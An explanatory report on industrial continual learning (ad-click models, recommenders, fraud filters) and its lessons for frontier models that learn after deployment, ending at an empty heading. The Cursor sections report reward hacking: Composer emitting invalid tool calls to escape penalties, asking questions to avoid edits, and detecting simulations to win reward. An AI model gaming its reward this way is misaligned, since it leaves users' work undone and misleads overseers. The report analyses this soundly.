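# What industrial continual-learning experience predicts for frontier models that learn after deployment

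## What is industrial continual learning, and how would a learning frontier model differ?

Industrial continual learning is the practice of repeatedly retraining a machine-learning model on data from its own use while it continues to serve customers. Companies that sell advertising, recommend films and block fraudulent payments have done this for well over a decade. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, usually leave a released model unchanged until the next version, although a few products, including the coding tool Cursor, now update language models from user behaviour every few hours. If this practice spreads to models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, the older industries will have the longest record of what happens when a deployed model keeps learning, though it is unclear how good a guide that record would be.

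A model of this kind turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model makes a prediction, and a program compares it with what happened and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The record of what happened is called the label; for an advertisement, it might be "clicked" or "not clicked". A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. A model's weights are frozen if they stay fixed between releases, however many people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from an AI news site, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. In learning after deployment, data from the model's own use instead changes the weights while the model continues to serve users.

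### One advertisement, six steps

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that Google used at the time to predict clicks on search ads. The system is simple enough to follow through one full turn of the update loop, which every system of this kind repeats.

Suppose someone searches for trail shoes. The system collects the ads whose keywords match, and for each one the model predicts the chance of a click. It represents the search and the ad as a long list of features x (words in the query, words in the ad, the country and so on), nearly all of them zero, and holds a weight w for each feature. The prediction is

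p = σ(w · x)

where σ squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Say that for one ad p comes out at 0.05. Next, an auction combines p with the advertisers' bids to settle which ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays for a click. The winning ad goes on the page.

Then the system logs the outcome, y, as 1 for a click and 0 for none. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* points out that nobody has responded to an ad at the moment it appears, so a system that logs too early will record 0 for some ads that people later click. The delay can be longer for purchases, since a person may buy days after seeing the ad. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), an account of the recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describes a store on disk that holds the details of each request until the matching action arrives.

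The fourth step changes the weights. In the plainest version of the method each weight moves by

Δw = −η (p − y) x

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that limits how far one example can push. If the person clicked, p − y is −0.95, and the weight of every feature present in that impression rises by 0.95η. If the person did not click, the same weights fall by 0.05η. So a click pushes nineteen times as hard as a non-click, and the pushes cancel out when one showing in twenty earns a click, which is exactly the rate the model predicted. Google's version gave each feature its own learning rate, so that a weight with a long history behind it moves less than a new one. That refinement cut one standard measure of ranking error by 11.2%, in a setting where McMahan and colleagues counted 1% as large.

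Checking the model takes almost no extra work, because it already had to predict before anyone knew the answer. It trains on each example only after making that prediction. Google's engineers compare the predictions with the clicks that followed and total the errors for each hour, with separate figures for countries and query topics.

The last step is releasing the updated model. Google copied the trained model to many data centres, where it scored the next search. ByteDance's models are several terabytes, too large to replace whole while they are serving, so about once a minute the system sends only the user and item entries that have changed since the last transfer. It refreshes the rest of the network once a day.

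### Ads, recommendations and abuse

Ad-click models estimate the chance that a person will click an advertisement, or buy something after clicking it. Clicks and purchases supply the labels, which are plentiful and easy to collect but noisy. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note that in their own production system, a person who did not click may never have seen the ad. They retrain that system daily. The purchase-prediction model in *TWICE* (2026) updates hourly, starting from the previous hour's checkpoint and training only on records that have arrived since.

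An out-of-date model loses the seller money in the ad auction. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains that advertisers bid and pay only for responses the seller can measure, so the seller has to convert a bid per click into a value per showing. Suppose a simplified auction ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. One advertiser bids $2.00, and an old model predicts a 5% chance, which values the showing at 10 cents. But people have tired of the ad, and the true chance is now 3%, so the showing is worth only 6 cents. A rival bidding $1.00 with a true chance of 8% would have brought in 8 cents. The auction picks the first ad, so the seller loses an average of 2 cents per showing, and systems of this size make billions of predictions a day.

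Recommenders predict which of many films, videos or products a person will want next. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model that composes the whole homepage. Its labels come from what members do with the page. A series watched through in one night earns a high reward, ten minutes of a film earns less, and a title started and abandoned counts against the model. Every day the team continues training from the previous day's checkpoint on a mixture of new and older data, using the older data to guard against forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. At longer intervals it runs a large training pass over much more of the history. Without these updates, the model would lag behind changing tastes and have little information about titles added since it was last trained. *GenPage* does not measure the effect of the daily update by itself, but gains in this business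 are usually small. The paper calls a 0.24% lift in Netflix's main engagement metric, from the new model as a whole, one of the largest algorithm-driven gains in recent years.

Not all recommenders are updated daily or hourly. Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025) write in *Continual Recommender Systems* that periodic retraining is common and that more frequent updates are often infeasible at industrial scale.

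Abuse filters estimate whether a payment, message or account is part of a fraud or an attack. Stripe's Radar, which screens online payments, weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of each transaction in under a tenth of a second. Only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*, so the labels that matter most are rare. They also arrive late. Stripe predicts, among other things, whether a payment will end in a fraudulent dispute, and cardholders can't dispute a charge until they notice it. A payment that the filter blocks never leads to a dispute. In a talk on Stripe's fraud models published by InfoQ, the speaker gives an example in which the validation data are already two months old when the new model goes live.

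Even so, Stripe was advertising daily retraining by 2021. Fraud changes rapidly, according to the company's announcement in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Over Radar's first seven years, attacks shifted from mostly stolen cards towards a mix that includes rapid card testing. Merchants lose money when a stale filter misses fraud and when it turns away honest customers.

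### What fresher weights are worth

In one of the better-known measurements, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance took seven days of public ad-click data and trained a model on the first five. They then replayed the last two days while sending updated weights to the serving copy at different intervals. They scored each version by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model without updates averaged about 79.4. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, and updating hourly raised it to 79.78. Updating every half hour added only another 0.02, for a score of 79.80.

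Liu and colleagues' live test on a ByteDance ads model found a far larger gain, with continuous training improving AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. They do not state how old the batch-trained model was, so we can't reliably estimate from this result how much updating a model an hour sooner would help. The result is still good evidence that continuous training mattered for that product.

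The 2026 measurement by Ploshkin and colleagues is easier to interpret. They held the weights fixed and kept every user's history up to date, and the model's lead over the existing production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The lead in their main offline comparison was 0.81%. If the decline continued at that rate, the lead would be gone in a little over two weeks, but a four-day test cannot establish that it would.

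Whether such a loss justifies retraining depends on how much it costs compared with retraining. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* treats the problem as choosing a retraining schedule, given the expected error at time j of a model trained at time i and the dollar value, α, of one percentage point of accuracy. An advertising company with a huge α retrains constantly, while a business with a small α can wait.

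### Weights, notes and new releases

Ploshkin and colleagues' test also distinguishes outdated weights from outdated information, which look alike from the outside. Their model got worse despite having fresh information about each user, because the weights that interpreted that information were becoming outdated.

The same confusion arises with chatbots. Many use retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a set of documents and places what it finds in the model's input. Many also keep saved memories. Transformer describes Claude's as chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file. Neither retrieval nor saved memory changes the model's weights. A practical test is to wipe the database and see whether the new behaviour survives, which it will only if it is stored in the weights. A saved memory also normally affects one user, while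 a changed weight affects everyone who receives the checkpoint.

Notes may be a better substitute for learning in chatbots than one industrial result suggests. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, tested a Yandex model that reads a stored summary of each user's past. Letting the summaries go stale for five days reduced the model's advantage by 0.38 points, and using six-month-old weights reduced it by 3.40. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But spread evenly over these very different periods, the losses come to about 0.08 points a day for the summaries and 0.02 for the weights, which reverses the order. A language model can also read an instruction in its notes and follow it, which an ad-click model cannot, so notes may help a chatbot more than they help an ad ranker.

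Periodic new releases come closer to learning after deployment, since a developer may well train next year's model on this year's conversations, which puts user data into the weights. Learning after deployment has a much shorter loop, in which one version's behaviour produces the data that trains its successor hours or days later, while people are still using it. The difference is one of degree, and Netflix does both kinds of training.

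### A general agent in the same loop

A general agent is a model that uses tools to carry out varied, multi-step tasks. A learning agent would also update its weights from its own work. For example, a bookkeeper might ask it to find out why a supplier's invoices do not match the payments, and to correct the records.

The agent takes several hundred actions, such as opening files, running queries, writing to the supplier and changing ledger entries, whereas the ad system predicts a single probability and displays an ad. The agent's log is a long transcript that ends with a "thanks" or no reply, and a mistake may not be found until the annual audit. The update should make the helpful actions more likely and the harmful ones less likely, but nobody has labeled which were which. Wang and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem at Netflix. Their method gives every title on the page its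 own reward, which works because the model represents each title with a single symbol. They point out that if a title took several symbols, it would be unclear how to divide one reward among them. The bookkeeping agent gets, at best, one vague reward for a whole afternoon of work. Engineers also gather the training data and define the problem for an ad-click model. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to do both itself, gathering the data from new experience.

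Four differences could make industrial experience a less reliable guide to frontier models that learn after deployment. First, an ad-click model makes the same kind of prediction billions of times, while an agent meets tasks that its developer never listed. Second, a click gives the ad model a yes-or-no result to learn from, but much of an agent's work ends without feedback that a training program could rely on. Third, the ad system displays an ad and a person decides what to do next, whereas an agent sends the email, runs the code or moves the money itself. Fourth, a badly chosen ad costs a cent or two, while a badly chosen action can wipe out a company's accounts.

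## Do any deployed language models already learn from their users?

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two language models on how users behaved while working with them. Tab shows the user a suggestion to accept or ignore, so its job is much like an ad-click model's. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor used much the same method for both, so comparing them gives an early look at what changes when a model that learns from its users also takes actions.

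### Tab and the 25% threshold

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code. It runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key and reject it by continuing to type, so every suggestion shown gets a free label almost immediately.

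Cursor wanted Tab to interrupt less. Sometimes the programmer's next step can't be predicted from the code, so any suggestion is a distraction. In 2022 GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, handled this with a small separate model, much like an ad-click model, that scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed Tab itself using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts, a program scores the result with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

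In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The model maximizes its average reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. The designer doesn't have to program in that rule or ask the model to estimate p. To get a different threshold t, the designer could set the reward at 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

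The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer, so Tab interrupted them less, which was the aim. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and they would again accept about 30, but rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Neither figure measures the quality of the accepted code.

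Tab also shares a limitation with Stripe's fraud filter, which provides no data on what would have happened if a blocked payment had gone through. When Tab shows nothing, nobody learns whether the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion. If Tab made too few suggestions in one programming language, its log would contain few examples that could correct the mistake. Some randomness in the model's choices helps because it keeps producing examples of actions the model would usually avoid.

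### Why Cursor has to release a model to train it

An ad-click model can learn from last week's log, whichever version of the model chose the ads. Tab's method is stricter. It rests on a result called the policy gradient theorem, in which the policy is the model's rule for choosing an action a (a particular suggestion, or none) in a situation s (the state of the code):

∇J = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

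J is the average reward, R is the reward for one action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action. ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. For each action, the formula pushes the weights in that direction if the reward was positive and in the opposite direction if it was negative, then averages the pushes. But the average must be taken over on-policy data, meaning actions chosen by the same version of the model that is being updated.

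Suppose the old version of Tab showed a certain bad suggestion half the time, and the updated version shows it one time in twenty. The old log then contains that suggestion ten times as often as a log from the new version would. Training the new version on the old log without correcting for this would penalize the suggestion ten times too heavily, and might also suppress some good suggestions that resemble it.

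Cursor has to release Tab repeatedly during training, because each release supplies the data for the next step. A full cycle of release and training took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described the process. An advertising company can keep a doubtful checkpoint off the live system and continue training on its existing log, but if Cursor did the same, it would soon run out of suitable data.

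### Composer's five-hour loop

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they wanted real sessions as well because a simulation can copy the programmer's computer closely, but the programmer is much harder to copy. The model can also sometimes detect a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, describes the model doing this and trying tricks to get a better reward there.

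Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could use several versions of Composer in one day.

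Some of the engineering resembles that of ByteDance, which sends out only the parts of its recommender that have changed. Composer 2 is about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped Cursor build the system, says a file of the changes from one training step can be about 20 times smaller than the model. Cassano says the live loop uses the same transfer system.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the results on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users over the same period. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are respectable gains for a model already in use, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also don't say whether the reward included edit survival. If it did, the test mostly shows that training improved the measure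 it targeted, which is weaker evidence that programmers were better off.

Learning from live users is also inefficient. In a simulation, the trainer can have the model attempt one task 16 or even 128 times. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the trainer can see that the model is able to do the task and that the two failures were poor attempts. A real request yields only one attempt, so when it fails, the trainer can't easily tell whether the attempt was poor or the request was impossible. Expensive processors also sit idle while the system waits for on-policy data. As Cassano points out, people won't use a bad model, so it has to be good before it can get any feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main stage of reinforcement learning, which takes place in environments built to resemble Cursor sessions.

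Most Composer users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work for longer in the background. Feedback would arrive less often, but they think it would be clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. That seems plausible for a program that either runs or doesn't, but less so for the bookkeeping agent, whose mistakes might stay hidden until the audit.

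### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. At first, Cursor threw away any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures received no negative reward.

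Jackson and colleagues describe these broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without anything like a plan. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, and success scores 1 while failure scores −1. Honest attempts then average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Because probabilities must add up to 1, something else has to become more likely, possibly broken calls. Training never makes broken calls less likely in turn, because the training data leaves them out. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as failures.

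The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which programmers want an agent to do when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward, this incentive never reversed, however rarely Composer edited, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

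Both hacks depend on the reward the model gets for holding back. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of 0 for showing nothing, because a missed suggestion does a programmer very little harm. Leaving that option unpunished was safe in a suggestion tool, but it became a loophole in Composer, an agent whose job doesn't get done when it holds back.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, but in the second case they credit monitoring with catching it, which suggests that the tests before release had missed it. The fix also depended on someone knowing that a falling editing rate was a bad sign. Developers of an agent with a wider range of jobs would have many more such rates to watch, and it would often be unclear whether a given rate should rise or fall.

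### From Cursor to Grok Build

Cassano's interview, recorded a few weeks after Composer 2 launched in March 2026, is the latest detailed first-hand account of the live loop. He said that Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours and trying to shorten that interval, but that longer tasks would eventually force it to ship less often. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published that May, credits the new model's improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

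SpaceX, which also owns the Grok developer xAI, has since bought Cursor. Cursor announced that the deal would give it access to far more computing power for training. On 30 November 2026 SpaceX retired the Cursor name and brought its coding products together as Grok Build. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that the desktop editor kept working as before. The existing Grok Build terminal tool now runs on Cursor's agent software. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop survived the change. Even if it did, it could not cover everything the product does, because the terminal tool also offers models from Anthropic and Google, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), and SpaceX cannot retrain another company's closed model.

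xAI has made a broader claim about Grok itself. In early 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to Grok 4.20, which BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) attributes to a "Rapid Learning Architecture". Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which the company deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and checks the result with A/B tests. If that is accurate, it would be learning after deployment in a general-purpose frontier model. But both accounts are second-hand, and xAI has published no technical description of the kind that Cursor gave for Tab and Composer. A company could also deliver weekly improvements by changing the model's instructions or tools, or by ordinary retraining on data that has nothing to do with its users. By November xAI was describing a conventional sequence for Grok 4.8. Musk said that the model had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, with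 a limited rollout to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

No public technical account shows OpenAI, Anthropic or Google running a loop like Cursor's on their main models. Laboratories use feedback from users to prepare new releases, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but each release's weights stay frozen while people use it.

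The term "continual learning" can make the practice look more common than it is. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) uses it for a project at Thomson Reuters that further trained Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run for the larger model took three weeks and cost under $450,000. The team used curated data, and the models did not go on learning from their users.

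### What present methods can learn

Cursor's figures come from one company and one field. Two benchmark studies from 2026 examine more broadly how well language models learn from a sequence of tasks.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether frontier models get better at a job by doing it. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. The database stores the prices of electronics in cents and other prices in dollars, and an agent that remembers quirks like this should need fewer queries as it goes along. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

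A strong model might do well on such a task without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its past experience and once without. Their measure of learning is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in its input, achieved on average 25.4% of the possible improvement over its score without experience. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Claude learned well in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but gained very little from experience with a codebase, the setting closest to Cursor's.

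Systems with dedicated memory software did no better than models given their plain history. ACE, which keeps written notes on lessons learned, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 at an average cost of $62.80 per run. The same model with its plain history gained 20.1% for $18.40. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory. That is slightly too broad, because Mem0, another memory system, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4. A common failure was sticking to an early wrong conclusion despite feedback. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026, and later models may do better. None of the twelve systems changed its weights, so the results don't cover Cursor's method or experimental models that edit their own weights.

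*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares weight updates with written notes by applying eight methods to the same small model, Qwen3-8B. It finds that a method's strengths depend heavily on what is changing.

One test trained the model on three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, finance questions, and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights alone, improved finance scores by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous version, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

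SDFT did badly in the second test, which required each method to learn 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without disturbing others that had stayed the same. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of a possible 1. According to the study, SDFT blends new facts with the model's old beliefs and corrupts some of those beliefs. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning and the closest of the eight methods to Cursor's approach, learned changed facts without the same damage. Its largest gain on the changed facts was 6.2 points.

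A third test used chains of actions in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B completed no three-step chains at first, but reached 40% after training on recordings of a stronger agent's successes. On ten-step chains it reached only 6.7%. A frontier model would often not have a stronger agent to learn from.

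In the last test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. The reports only weakly predict share prices, so the model is often rewarded for a lucky guess. With GRPO, the model got worse on both past and future years, while with SDFT its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. The methods might rank differently on larger models, but GRPO's weakness with noisy rewards matters for Cursor's approach, because Jackson and colleagues also describe their live reward as noisy. They reduce the noise by averaging over very large batches, and Cursor has enough users to fill one every five hours. An agent that did fewer, longer jobs would have far fewer rewards to average.

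## When does experience with one learning system predict another?

Cursor trained Tab and Composer by much the same method, yet a reward of zero for holding back was harmless in Tab and became a loophole in Composer. So when using a result from one system to predict another, it is better to check whether the mechanism that produced it is at work in both, since a shared update loop isn't enough.

When Stripe's fraud filter blocks a payment, for instance, no one sees what would have happened if the payment had gone through. An agent's decisions also determine which outcomes can be observed. If the bookkeeping agent corrects a ledger entry, its log won't show what would have happened if it had asked the supplier first. What fraud teams know about these gaps in their data should therefore apply to agents too, even though a fraud filter and an agent look very different.

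The decline that Ploshkin and colleagues measured is a weaker guide. Their model could adapt to a general change in how people respond only through new weights, whereas an agent can also read about the change in its notes. We can therefore infer little from their result about how fast an agent with frozen weights would go out of date.

Even when both systems have the mechanism, it may be far stronger in one. For feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data used to train its successor, theorists have worked out some of the quantities that affect this strength.

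### Models that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers jam the road that a traffic forecast recommended (Hardt, 2026, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*).

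Write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that people generate while that model is in use. Retraining means choosing the weights that predict best on the data from the previous model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here the loss, ℓ, measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the example z. If retraining leaves the weights unchanged, the model is performatively stable, and further rounds won't change them either.

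Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the weights change. The earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data move by one unit. Strong convexity, γ, requires the loss to curve upwards like a bowl, with a curvature of at least γ everywhere, so that it has a single lowest point.

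Perdomo and colleagues prove that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

εβ/γ < 1

then the distance shrinks every round, and retraining converges on the same stable model from any starting point. They also show that without any one of these assumptions, retraining can fail to settle.

Traffic can illustrate one of the paper's examples. Suppose a model forecasts the chance that a road will jam. If the forecast is 50% or more, everyone avoids the road and it stays clear. If the forecast is lower, everyone takes the road and it jams. Retraining after a clear day moves the forecast to 0%, which causes a jam. Retraining after the jam moves it to 100%, which clears the road, and the cycle repeats forever. No finite ε describes these drivers, because a tiny change in the forecast around 50% can reverse what all of them do.

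### A loop can settle on a misleading number

Suppose a site predicts what share of its visitors will click on a video. If the prediction had no influence, 10% would click. But the site gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, and each percentage point of predicted clicks adds ε points to the real figure. With squared loss, (y − θ)², the best single estimate is the average outcome, so each round of retraining gives

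next estimate = 0.1 + ε × last estimate

For this loss β and γ are both 2, so the convergence condition is simply ε < 1.

With ε = 0.5 and a first estimate of 0, retraining produces estimates of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and they settle at 0.2, twice the click rate without influence. With ε = 1.1, the first four estimates are 0.1, 0.21, 0.33 and 0.46, and the eighth would exceed 1. A click rate can't be higher than 1, so the estimate stops at 1. A site that retrained daily would reach this cap in about a week.

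At 0.2, the model forecasts that 20% of visitors will click, and 20% do, so Google's routine check of predictions against clicks would find no error. But half of those clicks come from the video's position, so anyone who reads the 20% as a measure of interest in the video overestimates it by a factor of two. In general, the model settles at 0.1/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.9 the convergence condition still holds, and the model settles on the forecast that every visitor will click. A stable loop is therefore one in which the forecasts match the clicks they help cause, and those forecasts can be far from what the developer wanted to measure.

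Influence often differs between videos, and this can put them in the wrong order. Equal influence would double every estimate and leave the order unchanged, which might be good enough for a site that uses only the order. But suppose a second video would attract 12% of visitors without any influence, and its ε is 0.2 because it sits on a page where position matters less. Its estimate settles at 0.15, so the model ranks it below the first video, although more people want to watch it.

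Perdomo and colleagues also distinguish the stable model from the optimal one, which has the smallest error on the data it brings about. They illustrate this with a coin whose odds respond to the forecast. Say the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, and it is accurate. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance is then about 77%. Overstating the odds makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds. Evidence that recommenders have made people's tastes easier to predict in a similar way is disputed, but the incentive exists in principle. When the model's influence is weak, the stable and optimal models are close together. Both definitions concern prediction error, so a model could do well on either while leaving its users worse off.

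### What happens when the influence is strong?

Hardt argues that real platforms have too much influence for a theory of small effects. His remedy is a penalty, δ, on large predictions, which changes the recursion to

next estimate = (0.1 + ε × last estimate) / (1 + δ)

With ε = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the runaway estimate settles at 0.25. That value means little because it depends on the developer's choice of δ, but a video with twice the underlying appeal would settle at 0.5, so the two would still be ranked correctly. Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. This conclusion requires the influence of display ranking to be similar across items. When he extends the analysis to unequal influence, each item's estimate can be stretched by a different amount, which is how the less popular video ranked higher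 in the earlier example.

His theory also offers a way to measure the influence. In the first example, the estimate rose by 0.05 and then by 0.025, and the ratio of the second step to the first is ε, 0.5. Subtracting half of 0.1 from 0.15 recovers the original rate of 10%. A developer could therefore use three consecutive checkpoints to work out how much of the click rate the model caused, but only if nothing else changed in the meantime. In practice, tastes and competitors change too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies loops in which the model causes some of the shift and the outside world causes the rest. Hardt notes that when the world is drifting, the ratio no longer isolates the model's influence unless the developer knows something about how the world drifts.

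### From click models to agents

Google's 2013 click model fits the original theory fairly well. Its loss is convex in the weights, and a small penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex. Its sensitivity is harder to judge, because a tiny change in one prediction can change who wins an auction and so which ad a person sees. But averaged over billions of auctions with different bids, a small change in the weights should alter only a small share of results. For most people, interest in a product such as trail shoes also depends little on Google's model.

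Neural networks don't have a bowl-shaped loss in their weights. Many modern recommenders are neural networks, so the theory had this gap well before anyone proposed agents that learn after deployment. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) close part of the gap. They treat the data as depending on the model's predictions and require the loss to be curved only in those predictions. Squared loss meets this requirement for any network. If the predictions influence the data weakly enough, retraining converges to a stable model or to a small region around one. They tested this on real data with a simulated reaction, in which people the classifier rejects change some of their details and try again.

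In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter assumption about the data: a new model may change how common each kind of case is, but it can't introduce new kinds. That is reasonable for a filter that judges applications but fits an agent poorly, since a checkpoint that has learned to use a new tool will produce transcripts unlike any in the old log.

Reward training causes a further problem. An agent's average reward is the sum of the rewards for its possible actions, each weighted by the action's probability, so it is a linear function of those probabilities and has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues show that with a loss of this shape, retraining can oscillate forever, however weak the model's influence on its data. Suppose programmers slightly prefer clarifying questions after using a version that never asks any, and slightly prefer direct edits after using one that always asks.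 If each round of training fully maximised the reward, the agent would alternate between never asking and always asking. Developers usually take small steps and may penalise a new version for differing from the last one, which would dampen the swings. Violent oscillation therefore seems unlikely in practice, but the proof that retraining will settle no longer applies.

The original theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the population carry over some of its earlier behaviour. In the video example, suppose that visitors form habits, so the click rate also includes ε times the previous round's rate. Each new estimate is then 0.1 + 2ε × the last estimate, and the estimates converge only if ε is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the estimate would settle at 0.2 without habits, but with them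 it climbs by 0.1 every round until it reaches the cap.

An agent has many lasting effects that influence later versions. Composer's edits stay in the codebase, where the next version reads them, and programmers adapt their requests to the version they used last week. An update loop that was safe in a product without such lasting effects may therefore be unstable in an agent, even if each update has the same immediate effect on users.

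Brown and colleagues analyse one possible response, which is to retrain only after people have finished adjusting to the current model. When groups react at different speeds, this requires less retraining and takes about as long overall. Cursor can't wait in this way without slowing its training, because each step needs fresh on-policy data. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) calls releasing after every update, as Cursor does, "greedy" deployment, and saving up several updates for each release "lazy" deployment.

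Hardt has a more encouraging result for language models that retrain on a mixture of real text and text from their predecessors. Any fixed share of real text is enough to pull the model back to the real distribution. If 90% of the text comes from the previous model, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. But these models learn by imitating text, and an agent that learns from rewards would need some other signal that it can't influence. Whether a program runs comes close to such a signal, while a user's thanks are much easier for the agent to influence.

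### Are recommenders a useful precedent?

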